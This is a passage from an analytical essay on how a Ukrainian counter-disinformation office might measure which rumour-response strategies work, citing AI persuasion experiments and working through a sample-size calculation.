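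Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia in 2026 intensified disinformation via AI, media, and proxy networks* reports that the United Ukraine analytical centre has proposed that Ukraine stop concentrating on individual fakes and attack the narrative frames behind them. The centre also wants a single response protocol for the CCD, fact-checkers and foreign partners. Attacking the frames may well be an improvement, since Russian networks can produce new fakes faster than anyone can refute them. The report includes no results from trying the proposal, so an office that adopted it would need a way to tell whether it was working.

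### Learning which strategy worked

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations, each with a measured change in opinion, to train a model that predicts which reply will persuade best. Choosing replies this way made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A wartime office has no comparable record of its strategies' results, and without measured outcomes neither a machine nor an analyst can learn which strategy worked.

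Collecting such a record would take a long time. Suppose 30% of unanswered rumours keep growing, compared with 20% of those that the office answers. If the office decided at random which rumours to answer, a standard formula gives the number of cases it would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

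With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2, n is about 290, so the office would need about 580 rumours. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 112 incidents aimed at Ukraine in 2025, and at that rate the experiment would last more than five years. Local rumours are far more common, so an experiment using them could finish sooner, but a lesson about village chat groups might not apply to a campaign aimed at German voters. The enemy would also change its methods during the experiment.

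No responsible office would decide at random whether to answer a rumour that might send people onto a shelled road. It could randomly vary less risky choices, such as which of two truthful versions to publish or whether the mayor or the commander delivers the message, and then compare traffic on the road or calls to a local hotline. Counting only views would be a mistake, because software trained on views will learn to attract attention, and a widely discussed denial may be spreading the rumour.

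A simpler method is for the duty officer and the machine each to record a prediction before a release, such as how many of the town's residents will leave by morning. After a hundred cases, the office would know which of them predicts the audience's behaviour better. That would help it decide whose advice to follow, but it wouldn't show whether a different answer, or none, would have kept more people at home.
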